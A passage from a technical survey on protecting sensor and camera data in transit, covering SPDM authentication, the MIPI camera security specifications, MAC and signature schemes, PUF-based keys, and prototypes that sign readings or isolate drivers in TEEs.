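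3. The sensor signs the record of the exchange with its identity key, adds a MAC made with a session key, and sends both along with c.
4. The processor verifies the signature, recovers K, derives the same session keys and checks the MAC.
5. The processor sends its own MAC over the record, and the sensor checks it.

Someone listening on the bus sees the public key and c, but neither reveals K. An interposer can try to replace the processor's temporary public key with its own. The sensor then signs a record that contains the interposer's key, while the processor's record contains the original, so the signature fails verification. The interposer can't forge a valid signature without the sensor's private key.

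As with TPM sessions, this protection depends on checking certificates. If the processor accepts any certificate chain, an interposer can present its own chain, sign with its own key and complete every step.

The five steps identify the sensor to the processor, but the sensor does not verify the processor's identity. Another chip on the bus could therefore open its own valid encrypted session with the sensor and send it settings. To prevent this, the sensor needs either mutual authentication, in which the processor also signs the record, or a key that the manufacturer has loaded into both chips. Both options are part of SPDM, but it does not require either.

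### A protocol with few mandatory parts

OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project, lists only four SPDM commands as mandatory. Three negotiate the version, capabilities and algorithms, and the fourth retrieves a response that wasn't ready when first requested. Certificates, challenges, measurements and key exchange are all optional, so a listing of SPDM support on a data sheet doesn't establish that a device implements any of them. Secure sessions also require SPDM 1.1 or later.

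NVIDIA (2025) documents devices that use SPDM 1.1 to answer challenges and sign measurements, but the supported commands it lists do not include key exchange. If a sensor worked this way, an interposer could pass the challenge through to it, return the genuine signature and then alter every later reading. Authenticating the sensor protects its readings only if they are secured with keys from the same exchange.

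DMTF publishes its specifications openly and maintains *libspdm*, a reference implementation that covers versions 1.0 to 1.4, so outsiders can examine both. The specifications became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). But SPDM leaves the format of application data to other standards, which still have to specify where the tags go in a video stream.

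### The MIPI Camera Security Framework

The MIPI Alliance has published specifications for authenticating cameras and protecting their buses, partly in response to regulation. In *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements*, Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024) describe UN R155, a United Nations rule on vehicle cybersecurity that by July 2024 was binding for road vehicles sold in 64 countries. The rule's examples of vulnerabilities include hardware added to intercept messages, unauthorised replacement sensors and manipulated sensor data.

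Ideguchi (2025), in *Overview of security problems for CMOS Image Sensors for Automotive*, adds malicious I2C commands to the list and points out that even a counterfeit sensor with no malicious function can be dangerous, because it may produce worse images than the part it replaced. Ideguchi's institute in Japan, AIST, was planning a common set of security requirements for these sensors. It had not yet decided whether to assume that attackers have physical access, or whether the requirements should cover the light entering the sensor.

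The MIPI framework consists of four specifications, with the dates here from MIPI Alliance's *Current Specifications*.

| Specification | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Camera Service Extensions (CSE) 2.0 | April 2024 | Tags and optional encryption for image data on CSI-2 |
| Camera Security 1.0 | August 2024 | Authentication of components and management of keys, using SPDM |
| Camera Security Profiles 1.0 | August 2024 | Common sets of options, so that products from different companies work together |
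| Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE) 1.0 | November 2025, released in December | Tags and optional encryption for the I2C control channel |

A car's camera may be several metres from the computer that uses its pictures, with bridge chips along the way that convert the signal for a long cable. Some network security standards protect each stretch of cable separately. Each bridge then removes and reapplies the protection, and a compromised bridge can change the picture between those steps. In the MIPI design, the sensor computes an authentication tag and the receiving processor checks it, so the bridges only forward the data and can't alter it unnoticed.

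MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes this as protection across all physical attack points. The description is fair for the cables and bridges, but not for the scene or the processor's memory.

### CMAC and GMAC

CSE 2.0 offers two ways to compute a tag. Both use AES, a standard cipher that encrypts 16-byte blocks under a secret key K. To compute AES-CMAC, the sensor splits the data into blocks M₁, M₂ and so on, and mixes each one into the result so far:

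Xᵢ = AES(K, Xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

The final block is adjusted slightly, and the last result is the tag. Computing the tag needs little more than an AES circuit, which suits a cheap sensor. But the sensor must finish each block before starting the next, so the speed of a single chain of AES operations limits the data rate.

AES-GMAC replaces most of the encryption with multiplication. The sensor encrypts a block of zeros once to get a secret number H, and then computes

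Xᵢ = (Xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ) · H

where the multiplication follows the rules of a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. Written out in full, the result for n blocks is M₁·Hⁿ ⊕ M₂·Hⁿ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Mₙ·H. The terms don't depend on each other, so several multipliers can work on different blocks at once. To get the tag, the sensor combines this result with a mask, which it makes by encrypting a value called the initial value, or IV.

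Pisipati and Elias's *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation* gives an example with every intermediate value. The multiplications produce a hexadecimal number that begins 82565da2, and the mask begins fc2c2160. Combining them gives the tag, which begins 7e7a7cc2.

The mask is also GMAC's weak point. If a sensor uses the same IV twice with one key, the two masks are identical, and an attacker can cancel them out by combining the two tags. This leaves an equation whose only unknown is H. Solving it gives a short list of candidates for H, and an attacker who has H can forge tags. CSE builds the IV from the packet header to avoid such repeats. In the published example, the 12-byte IV starts with the sensor's identifier, 39, and also contains 425241, part of the frame number. The frame number keeps the masks different as well as exposing replays, and the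 chips need a new key before it restarts from zero. CMAC doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use an IV.

According to MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework*, CMAC is for sensors with limited hardware that typically send less than 2 billion bits per second, and GMAC is for faster ones. A 1080-line camera at 30 frames per second sends data well below that rate. At 10 bits per pixel, an 8-megapixel car camera running at 45 frames per second produces about 3.8 billion bits, or 29 million AES blocks, per second.

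The choice may be narrower in practice. Pisipati and Elias report that the specification names GMAC with a 128-bit key and a 16-byte tag as the minimum, and that the main profiles omit CMAC. A sensor that supports only CMAC therefore might not work with a receiver that supports only those profiles.

With GMAC, the sensor can also encrypt the picture using AES-CTR, which combines the pixels with a stream of pseudorandom bits. This protects the privacy of people in the picture but doesn't prevent or detect changes to it. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted data, the same bit flips in the decrypted pixel. The GMAC tag makes the change detectable, whether or not the sensor encrypts the picture.

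### One tag per packet or per frame

CSI-2 normally sends each line of a frame as a separate packet. CSE 2.0 defines two formats for adding tags, and a system uses one of them at a time. Service Extensions Packet (SEP) puts a header and footer around the packets and can carry a tag per packet, per data type or per frame. The simpler format, Frame-Based Service Extensions Data (FSED), adds up to three extra packets to a frame and supports only one tag per frame.

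The tags take up little room. For a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels at ten bits per pixel, one 16-byte tag per line adds 17,280 bytes, or about 0.7% of the frame. The new headers add somewhat more.

Timing makes a bigger difference. With a single tag for the frame, the processor can't verify anything until the last line has arrived, which at thirty frames per second can be 33 milliseconds after the first. It must either hold the frame until then or start work at once and discard the result if the check fails. With a tag on every packet, the processor can detect a change within one line and tell where it is. It should still reject the whole frame to avoid the colour shifts seen in the GlitchHiker attack.

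### Partial integrity

Computing a tag over every pixel uses power and heats the sensor, which degrades the picture. CSE 2.0 therefore lets the two chips negotiate protection for only part of each frame. Pisipati and Elias list the levels of protection, which the specification calls security variants.

| Variant | Integrity | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| SV-1 | Whole frame | Yes |
| SV-2 | Whole frame | No |
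| SV-3 and SV-3a | A repeating pattern of lines | No |
| SV-4 | A repeating pattern of pixel blocks | No |
| SV-5 | None | No |
| SV-VD | The manufacturer decides | The manufacturer decides |

An attacker with an interposer can change anything outside the protected part, and every check will still pass. Suppose the tags cover every fourth line of a 1,080-line frame. The attacker can rewrite the other 810 lines, including 75 lines of a road sign that is 100 lines tall.

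The effect on a model depends on how the software then processes the picture. If the software halves the picture by keeping only the odd-numbered lines, the model receives no protected lines, and the attacker controls every pixel of its input even though the sensor has computed valid tags and the processor has checked them.

Such edits needn't fill the frame. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) tested its defence against narrow stripes and small patches as well as full forged frames. The researchers recorded 26,232 frames from an experimental vehicle and inserted traffic signs into them afterwards.

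Keeping the pattern secret gives less protection if the pattern is regular. If every fourth line is protected, the pattern has only four possible starting positions, each giving a different set of lines. An attacker who knows the spacing and changes only one set has a three in four chance of missing the protected lines. If the sensor instead chose a quarter of the lines at random for each frame, an attacker who changed 20 lines would escape notice about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰).

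The patent application *Systems and Methods for Authenticating Image Data* (2021) describes a sensor that authenticates a sparse region of each frame. The processor can securely send the sensor a new region. Changing the region makes a long-running attack more likely to fail at some point, though an individual attack frame may still be accepted.

Partial integrity still stops cruder attacks. The HDMI adapter that fed a PC's video into a camera connector couldn't produce a tag for even one protected line. An attacker would also need the real sensor and an interposer fast enough to pass the protected lines through and replace the others in real time. The level of protection can vary from frame to frame, so a car could protect the whole picture while moving and only part of it while parked. Anyone who relies on the camera's tags needs to know which level was active.

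### The control channel and start-up time

Tags on images don't prevent someone from changing the camera's exposure until the image is black. CCISE protects the commands sent to the camera, using a tag on the data and optional encryption between the sensor and the processor. The MIPI Alliance first expected to begin adopting it in early 2024, and Hawkes and Wietfeldt later gave the end of 2024, but *What's New in MIPI Security* reports its release in December 2025. For about a year and a half before that release, manufacturers had a published MIPI specification for protecting the video but not the control channel.

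CCISE applies to the control interface of cameras and other sensors that use CSI-2. It doesn't cover motion sensors on ordinary buses, such as those in the ConfuSense experiments.

Authentication also takes time when the car starts, and a driver who shifts straight into reverse wants a picture immediately. The MIPI Alliance planned an optional mode for 2026 that halves the number of handshake operations needed before secure video can begin. Versions 1.1 of Camera Security and its Profiles were due in mid-2026, with CSE 2.1 and a new companion specification to follow. The MIPI Alliance list, whose newest entries date from 17 September 2026, still gives version 1.0 for Camera Security and its Profiles and 2.0 for CSE, and doesn't include the companion specification.

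Quantum-resistant signatures, which SPDM added in version 1.4, would make the start-up problem worse on a slow link. If the certificates use the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of these signature schemes, each must hold a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature. A chain of three would take at least a quarter of a second to cross a 400 kHz I2C bus, not including the time for the sensor's own signature.

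### What a tag costs on a slow bus

The following illustrative example uses plain I2C at 400 kHz, the six-byte accelerometer reading from earlier, and a simple packet format rather than CCISE's.

I2C needs nine bit times for each byte, eight for the data and one for the acknowledgement. Fetching the reading takes two address bytes, a register number and six data bytes, or 81 bit times. The start, repeated start and stop add about three more. Those 84 bit times last 0.21 milliseconds at 400,000 bits per second. A four-byte counter and an eight-byte tag add 12 × 9 = 108 bit times, or 0.27 milliseconds.

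| Contents | Bit times | Duration | Share of the bus at 1,000 readings a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 84 | 0.21 ms | 21% |
| Reading, counter and 8-byte tag | 192 | 0.48 ms | 48% |
| Reading, counter and 16-byte tag | 264 | 0.66 ms | 66% |

The version with the 8-byte tag takes up less than 5% of the bus at 100 readings a second, but nearly half at 1,000, so two such sensors would nearly fill it. The sensor could instead put ten readings in one packet with a single counter and tag. This would take about 68 bit times per reading, less than the unprotected version, because the readings also share the address bytes. But at 100 readings a second, the oldest reading in the packet would be 90 milliseconds older than the newest, which is a long delay for a drone's flight controller.

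Suppose the sensor reports 256 on its vertical axis, in a packet with the counter at 1001. The tag is the first eight bytes of CMAC(K, counter ‖ reading). If an interposer changes the 256 to 0, the tag the processor computes no longer matches the one in the packet.

If the interposer instead replays the original packet after the processor has accepted number 1050, the tag is correct but the counter is too low. Changing the counter to 1051 makes the tag wrong again.

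The attacker's remaining option is to guess the eight-byte tag. It has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so each guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of success. The bus can carry at most 2,083 of these packets a second. Filling it with guesses for a year would allow about 66 billion attempts, with roughly a 1 in 280 million chance that any would succeed. A well-designed processor would report a fault long before then.

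A four-byte counter lasts about 50 days at 1,000 readings a second. The chips must agree on a new key before the counter runs out and after any restart that sets it back to zero. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse recordings from the counter's previous run.

### Sensors on sale

Several manufacturers advertise image sensors with this kind of protection, but their claims are hard to compare. OMNIVISION (2023) announced in September 2023 that its OX08D10 car camera sensor complied with CSE 2.0. The specification is dated seven months later, so the company presumably worked from a draft. New Electronics' *OMNIVISION unveils TheiaCel technology and new automotive image sensor* repeated the claim and reported that samples were available. The company's announcement of the OX08D10's successor, the OX08D20, lists cybersecurity "updated" to match CSE 2.0 as an improvement, which suggests that the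 older chip doesn't fully match the final text. OMNIVISION (2025) planned samples of the new sensor for November 2025 and mass production for the last quarter of 2026.

Sony (2025) offers comparable functions as an option on its IMX828, with samples planned for November 2025. These functions include using public-key cryptography to check that the sensor is genuine, detecting altered images and authenticating communication. The announcement mentions MIPI's long-distance cable standard but not its security framework, so the functions may be Sony's own design.

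Embedded Computing Design's *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS* describes onsemi image sensors that support certificates and pre-shared keys and put a MAC on the video. The sensors also send the values of important control registers with the picture, protected by a MAC. A processor that checks those values can detect a changed setting in the first frame it affects, even if the command that changed it was unprotected.

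For the receiving end, *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) presents a ready-made circuit design from Synopsys that companies can build into their processors. The design supports up to 16 independent security configurations, so cameras on the same link can have separate keys.

These are manufacturers' descriptions of their own products, and none mentions a car or phone with the protection switched on. They are good evidence that a sensor can compute tags at video rates, but weak evidence of how many sensors in use do so. The functions are often optional, and a carmaker can buy the chip without them or leave them disabled. Some laptop makers similarly left Microsoft's protocol for fingerprint readers unused.

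Independent checking is also difficult because the MIPI Alliance gives the security specifications only to its members. Outside researchers can read the full SPDM specification, but for CSE and CCISE they have to rely on summaries and on papers by engineers whose companies sell the products. Testers can use the values that NVIDIA and Synopsys produced to check that a new sensor and a new receiver compute the same tags, but not to check whether the receiver discards a frame with a wrong tag, whether it verifies the certificate chain, or whether someone can read the key out of the sensor.

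## Prototype sensors that sign or authenticate their own readings

Academic prototypes are easier to judge than commercial image sensors because their designers published the algorithms and measurements. Much of this work goes back to *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, a 2010 workshop paper by Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman of Microsoft Research. Saroiu and Wolman considered apps whose users gain by cheating, for instance by faking a location or altering a photo. They compared two designs, one in which isolated software on the phone signs the readings and one in which the sensor signs them itself. The paper was a design study, and Haider and Rinner note in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) that it offered no proof of concept.

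### Signing on the phone or in the sensor

*Trusted Sensors*, a patent application by Saroiu and Wolman (2011), describes both designs in detail. The only new hardware the software design needs is a TPM, the security chip from the TPM Genie experiment. The phone runs its usual operating system and apps in a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by a small program called a hypervisor. A separate virtual machine, which the user can't access, controls the sensors. When an app requests a photo, this second machine reads the camera and the clock, has the TPM sign both readings, and returns the result. Malware in the usual operating system can discard the photo but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

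In the other design, each sensor has its own key and signs a reading before sending it. Even a complete compromise of the phone's software then does not affect the signed data.

| | Isolated software signs | Sensor signs |
|---|---|---|
| What must work correctly | The hypervisor, the software that reads the sensors, the start-up checks, the TPM and the wires from the sensor | The sensor's key and signing code, and a counter in the TPM |
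| Extra hardware | A TPM | A protected key and a capable processor in every sensor |
| Main cost | A larger trusted computing base | Time, energy and money for each sensor |

It is hard to prove when a sensor signed a reading, because a secure clock in each sensor would be expensive. Saroiu and Wolman's solution is a shared counter in the TPM that goes up whenever a sensor signs something. Suppose the GPS receiver signs the time and location with counter value 41, the camera signs a photo with 42, and the GPS receiver signs again with 43. If the two GPS times are less than a minute apart, the camera must have signed the photo within that minute. The method works poorly indoors, where GPS signals are weak.

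A server must also verify that the camera and the GPS receiver are in the same phone. In the patent application, the server sends a nonce when the user registers, the TPM and all the sensors sign it, and the server stores their public keys. An attacker who already controls the phone at registration could register a sensor that is somewhere else. Apple avoids this registration step for Apple Reference Image. Husain and Nguyen report that Apple lists the camera sensor and the phone's security processor together in a signed manifest, and that both chips sign each capture.

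Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors*, later took up the programming tools that apps would need to use such readings.

### Signed readings and privacy

A signature that identifies a sensor also links all of that sensor's readings. A few weeks of signed locations are enough to show where someone lives and works, even if the person never gives a name.

Users can remove the signatures, but then they can no longer prove that their readings are authentic. Saroiu and Wolman therefore suggest the TPM's anonymous attestation, in which a certification authority vouches for a temporary key without revealing which TPM holds it. A later version doesn't need the authority.

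Haider, Höberl and Rinner, in *Trusted Sensors for Participatory Sensing and IoT Applications*, propose pseudonyms that change over time. An authority allows each phone only one active pseudonym, so one person can't pose as many. But the authority knows who holds each pseudonym, and changing pseudonyms adds little privacy if the phone keeps the same network address. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports a similar objection from developers to Apple's scheme, that its anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

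Signed readings can also reach people the user didn't intend. An app that receives a signed location can pass it to anyone, and they can verify the signature too. Saroiu and Wolman suggest that the phone use a witness-hiding proof to show that it has a valid signature without handing it over. The app can then check that the signature exists but can't prove this to anyone else. This suits a shop that gives discounts to regular visitors, but not a driver who wants an insurer to show a crash recording to a court, because the court needs to check the signature too.

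### TPMs beside the sensor

Dua, Bulusu and colleagues (2014), in *Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems*, built a trusted sensing peripheral, a small device that a volunteer carries along with a phone. The phone forwards the device's readings to a website, which might map traffic or air quality. The researchers knew of no phones with TPMs and considered phones too exposed to malware.

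The device contains an 8 MHz microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of memory, a temperature sensor, a GPS receiver, a Bluetooth module and a TPM. Its processor can't run data as code, and the design permanently disables reprogramming. The TPM therefore only has to attest to a firmware version number, rather than measure the software each time.

One RSA signature took 1.72 seconds and sending it took another 0.3, so the device could report about once every two seconds. That is fast enough for air quality but far too slow for a drone's IMU. Signing tripled the energy use, although signing in software would have used about twice as much energy as the TPM did. The hardware cost about $300 in March 2010, of which the TPM would account for only $6 if bought in bulk.

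Dua and colleagues projected a battery life of over 80 days with one reading every 30 seconds. Their measured currents average about 3.4 milliamps. At that rate, three 2,500 milliamp-hour batteries would last roughly 90 days if wired in parallel but only 30 in series, so the projection seems to assume parallel wiring.

A few years later, a camera called TrustEYE.M4 used a faster TPM. Winkler and Rinner's *Secure Embedded Visual Sensing in End-User Applications with TrustEYE.M4* describes a board five centimetres square with a 168 MHz microcontroller and an image sensor. When the camera detects motion, it encrypts the pictures with AES-256, signs them with a 2048-bit RSA key and uploads them to cloud storage. The owner's phone receives the decryption key when held near the camera during set-up, and later downloads and checks the pictures.

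The camera delivered about 16 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels. Encrypting and hashing a frame took less than 3 milliseconds, while motion detection took 42. The TPM took 172 milliseconds per signature, so it signed one combined hash for every 25 frames. The first frame in each group therefore waits about a second and a half for its signature. That delay hardly matters for a recording of a burglary, but it is too long for a model that controls a car's brakes.

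The key belongs to the board rather than the image sensor, which sits on a separate module plugged into a port. Someone with access to the port could attach a different image source, and the TPM would sign its pictures. Winkler and Rinner assume that the camera is in a private home where few people can reach it. They also recommend checking the firmware at start-up, which their prototype did not do.

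### How a PUF produces a stable key

A TPM is an extra chip that may be too expensive for a cheap sensor. Haider and Rinner instead used a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a device-specific secret from random manufacturing variations.

Ordinary memory can serve as a physical unclonable function (PUF). When a chip powers up, each memory cell settles on 0 or 1 before any software writes to it. Tiny differences between its transistors make most cells settle the same way every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. Another kind of PUF compares the speeds of pairs of oscillators designed to be identical.

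Neither kind produces exactly the same output every time. In *Securing Cloud-Based IoT Applications with Trustworthy Sensing*, Haider and Rinner found that up to 7.2% of the bits changed on an 8-bit microcontroller and up to 9.2% on a 32-bit one, both at room temperature. For oscillators on a programmable chip, up to 7.0% changed between 0 and 60 °C. A key with a single wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct these errors without storing the correct output.

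It does so with helper data, which the manufacturer computes once and the chip can store openly. The example below protects one bit of a key by repeating it five times.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Key bit 1, repeated | 11111 |
| PUF response at the factory | 01101 |
| Helper data (key bits ⊕ response) | 10010 |
| PUF response later, with one bit changed | 01001 |
| Later response ⊕ helper data | 11011 |
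| Majority | 1 |

Combining the later response with the helper data cancels the PUF's pattern and leaves the repeated key bit, plus any errors. With five copies of the bit, the majority is still correct if two are wrong.

Practical designs use more efficient codes. Haider, Höberl and Rinner chose one that turns 6 bits into 31 and corrects up to 7 errors. They also cut the error rate from 7% to 1.4% by pairing oscillators with clearly different speeds instead of neighbouring ones. At an assumed error rate of 2%, which leaves some margin, the code fails on about one block in 7.5 million. They took all their measurements at room temperature and had not yet studied ageing or changes in supply voltage.

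Helper data is safe to publish only if the PUF's responses are hard to predict. In the example, an attacker who reads 10010 knows that the response was either 01101 or its opposite, 10010. If zeros and ones are equally common, the attacker learns nothing about the key. But on both of Haider and Rinner's microcontrollers, about 64% of the memory cells started as ones, so an attacker who guesses the response with more ones will be right 64% of the time.

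The same weakness affects a full 128-bit key. One version of the memory-based design publishes 1,105 bits of helper data for such a key, which can reveal up to 977 bits about the response. With this bias, and treating the cells as independent, the response contains only about 720 bits of unpredictability. The usual security guarantee subtracts the most the helper data could reveal from the unpredictability of the response, which leaves nothing here. The key may still be secret, because helper data can reveal less than the maximum, but this calculation doesn't show that it is. For the earlier oscillator design, whose responses were 51% ones, the same calculation leaves about 105 bits.

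### Enrolment ties the key to a sensor

A stable key shows that the same chip is present as before, but not which chip it is. Haider and Rinner's enrolment process, which takes place before the sensor goes into use, makes that connection:

1. A trusted authority sends the PUF a challenge and receives its response.
2. The authority generates a key pair for the sensor and combines the private key with the response to make helper data.
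3. It signs a certificate containing the sensor's public key and an identifier, such as its serial number.
4. The sensor stores the helper data and the certificate.

Each time it starts, the sensor rebuilds its private key from the PUF. It sends every reading with a signature, its identifier and the certificate, so a receiver needs only the authority's public key to check the reading. The sensor also computes a MAC of its firmware at start-up and does not run if the MAC differs from a value in write-once memory.

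The authority handles each sensor's private key during enrolment, so someone who breaks into its systems could impersonate every sensor. Haider and Rinner reduce this risk by keeping the authority offline. Apple's camera sensor avoids the risk by generating its own key pair.

The prototype combined an OV5642 image sensor with a programmable chip that also contains two ARM Cortex-A9 processor cores. A signature took 6.27 milliseconds, within the 66.7 milliseconds between frames at 15 frames a second. The oscillator-based key storage needed 2,210 logic gates, and the helper data, certificate and firmware check took up about 230 bytes.

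These figures are less favourable to cheap sensors than they look. Haider and Rinner measured the signing time on a Cortex-A9, which is far more powerful than the 8-bit microcontroller they used to test the PUF. Their 160-bit signatures offer only about 80 bits of security, while the usual target is now 128. The PUF was in the programmable chip, not the image sensor. They argue that tampering would alter the PUF and destroy the key, but they report no tampering tests, and an interposer on the wires between the two chips would not affect the PUF.

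An image sensor's own pixels can provide an identity. Haider and colleagues cite a physical unclonable function (PUF) that compares fixed noise in pairs of pixels. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes to identify professional cameras by a hash of their factory calibration map, and phones by their pixel noise. Pixel noise leaves traces in every photo, so anyone with enough photos from a phone can estimate it. This makes it a poor secret, though it can still help to recognise a camera. The proposal also keeps ordinary signing keys in protected hardware.

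### Signatures or MACs

Speed makes MACs attractive to designers, as the TrustEYE.M4 measurements illustrate. The camera needed 1.2 milliseconds to hash a 40-kilobyte frame, and a hash-based MAC takes little longer than the hash. So the camera could have tagged each frame in a small fraction of the 172 milliseconds that the TPM took for a signature. The idea is older than most of the prototypes here. Winkler and Rinner cite a 2006 design for an image sensor with a stored key and a MAC circuit on the chip.

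A MAC is often enough to authenticate readings for a model on the same device, as in SensorGuard-RV. But MACs don't work for Dua and colleagues' volunteers, because every website would have to share a key with every volunteer in advance.

A signature does not require a shared key, but it is trustworthy only while the private key stays secret, and attackers have extracted signing keys from commercial cameras.

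Jang's *Signing Right Away* both protects the data between the sensor's chip and the main processor's chip and signs the finished file so that outsiders can verify it. The sensor doesn't need to sign anything, but outsiders have to trust the processor.

| Prototype | Where the key is | Time per signature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sensing peripheral, 2014 | TPM next to an 8 MHz microcontroller | 1.72 s | One report about every 2 s |
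| TrustEYE.M4, about 2014 | TPM next to a 168 MHz microcontroller | 172 ms | 16 frames a second, signed in groups of 25 |
| PUF-based camera, 2017 | Programmable chip next to the image sensor | 6.27 ms | Time to sign each of 15 frames a second |

The processors differ too much for the table to rank the algorithms, and all three results are now dated. In 2026, Apple built signing into a mass-market image sensor on the iPhone 18 Pro. It uses ECDSA, which produces much smaller signatures than RSA. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that human rights groups had been asking for such cameras for more than a decade.

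TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) explains that the phone's sensor restarts in a dedicated mode before signing, so it doesn't sign everything it captures. The feature therefore shows that a phone's sensor can sign a photo, but not that it can sign a continuous stream for a model.

*Neuer Sensorchip der ETH Zürich verhindert Deepfakes* (Christa, 2026) reports on hardware from ETH Zurich that secures recordings inside the image sensor. *This prototype camera is fighting the good fight against AI photography* (Hively, 2026) describes a camera that attaches a cryptographic proof of origin to each photo.

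### When software changes the signed data

If a sensor signs three temperatures (20, 21 and 27 °C) and the phone correctly reports their average, 22.7 °C, the signature no longer matches. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes the same problem in photojournalism, where routine cropping and exposure correction change a file's digital fingerprint.

Apple's servers develop the sensor's signed frame into the picture that people see, then sign that picture. Anyone who relies on the picture also relies on those servers, so it is not strictly true that people can "verify exactly what the camera sensor saw", as Apple advertises.

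Other designs put the trusted processing in different places. Saroiu and Wolman suggested that a server send the phone a small program to check and combine the signed readings, and use the phone's processor to attest that the program had run. *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues) processes video from an Android phone inside a TEE on a server. *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) moves the processing into the camera module, with a prototype built on a programmable chip. Because the module produces both the finished video and the proof of its authenticity, the rest of the phone can stay outside the trusted computing base. However, *ProvCam* needs extra hardware, and any later change to the video, such as resizing it for a model, still breaks the link between the video and its proof.

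In a design by Dua and colleagues, untrusted software processes the signed readings and a website checks a sample of the results. A volunteer's phone averages ten signed readings at a time and sends only the average. Occasionally the website asks for the ten original readings, verifies their signatures and recomputes the average. By then the phone has already committed to its average, and it can't predict which averages the website will check.

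If the phone falsifies a share p of the averages and the website checks a share q, each average has a chance pq of exposing the fraud, so the website catches the phone after an expected 1/(pq) averages. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, that is 50 averages, 5 of them false. A phone that falsifies more often is caught sooner, but the expected number of false averages is still 1/q. This is consistent with the experiments, where detection came within the first six false values. A handful of false averages is tolerable in a traffic map but not in a medical device that acts on each one.

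### Proofs over signed readings

A short mathematical proof called a SNARK can show that each result came from a stated calculation, without requiring trust in the software that ran it. *Trusted Single-Source Sensors using SNARKs* (Shams, Regnath and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a temperature sensor in a vaccine shipment. Its variant also checks that the inputs carry a valid signature, which prevents a device from inventing its input, as it could in ZK-SenseLM.

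The sensor reports a moving average and a measure of variation. The average follows the rule

new average = η × reading + (1 − η) × old average

where η is a small number such as 0.05. If the old average is 4 °C and the next reading is 6 °C, the new average is 4.1 °C. To prove this, the software rewrites the calculation as a set of equations in whole numbers, each with one multiplication. The first version used 11 equations and produced a proof for every reading. An improved version uses 6 equations and produces one proof for every ten readings.

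| Contents of a packet covering ten readings | Size |
|---|---|
| Readings alone | 90 bytes |
| Averages and variations, with an ordinary signature | 244 bytes |
| A proof for each reading | 10,230 bytes |
| One proof for all ten | 1,023 bytes |

On a laptop, making the improved proof took 7.9 milliseconds and checking it took 37. The paper also reports 60 milliseconds for making a proof on a Raspberry Pi, but for a variant without signed inputs, because the software for those wouldn't run there. In the design, a TEE on a microcontroller reads the temperature sensor and signs the data, but the sensor was simulated and the main tests ran on the laptop.

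A proof is hardly worthwhile for a calculation this small. The laptop computed a moving average in less than a microsecond, so a receiver could much more easily accept the signed readings and repeat the calculation. Shams and colleagues argue that repeating the work becomes unattractive as the data grows. Withholding the individual readings also gives some privacy, for example when they show how much electricity a household uses.

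Reducing the number of equations from 11 to 6 also has a drawback. The six equations start from a weighted sum of the ten readings, rather than the readings themselves, and prove only that the software combined this sum correctly with the old average. Trusted code therefore has to compute the sum before signing it, and that code could just as well compute and sign the final average. Receivers also have to trust the manufacturer, which generates the keys for making and checking proofs. With this kind of SNARK, anyone who keeps the secret random numbers used to generate the keys can forge proofs.

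Images are much harder. Halving the width and height of a 1920 by 1080 frame by averaging each block of four pixels produces 518,400 values per colour channel. Even at one equation per value, one channel of a single frame needs 86,400 times as many equations as the temperature example, before any model runs.

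## Prototypes that isolate the path from sensor to software

If a sensor has no key, the processor can't detect false readings from an interposer, but it can keep its own software away from the data it receives. This is worth doing because malware can spread to thousands of devices, while someone has to fit an interposer to each device by hand.

Most prototypes protect the path from sensor to software with access control, using hardware to let only trusted code reach the sensor and its data. SensorGuard-RV instead encrypts and tags each reading in hardware as it arrives, so ordinary software can carry the packet but can't read it or change it unnoticed.

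### What a TEE has to control

A TEE needs exclusive control of the bus controller, the DMA engine and the buffer. The bus controller's registers appear to the processor as memory addresses, and malware that can write to them can send the sensor new settings, as in the ConfuSense attack. Malware that can program the DMA engine can make the engine overwrite a buffer that the malware can't write to directly. If the buffer is in ordinary memory, malware can replace the readings.

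On the larger Arm processors in phones and single-board computers, TrustZone has an optional component that assigns whole peripherals, such as an SPI controller, to the Secure World, and another that assigns regions of main memory.

Setting these permissions takes little code, but the driver then has to run in the Secure World too, which is much harder to arrange. *LDR* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Linux driver for the MMA8451 accelerometer, which has only 510 lines but relies on 26 functions from elsewhere, many of them deep inside the Linux kernel. Operating systems for TEEs, such as the open-source OP-TEE, lack many of these functions because their designers keep the systems small to limit the TCB.

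Copying the missing parts of Linux into the TEE would greatly enlarge the TCB. Yan and colleagues instead moved the driver into the TEE and sent all its calls back to Linux. The accelerometer's sampling rate fell from 800 to 406 readings a second. Each call needs a switch between the TEE and Linux, which *CAPIO* (2025), a later paper on giving programs direct access to devices, describes as typically slower than a switch between an application and the kernel. The design was also insecure because the functions that read the bus ran in Linux, where malware could alter the data.

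### Splitting a driver by hand

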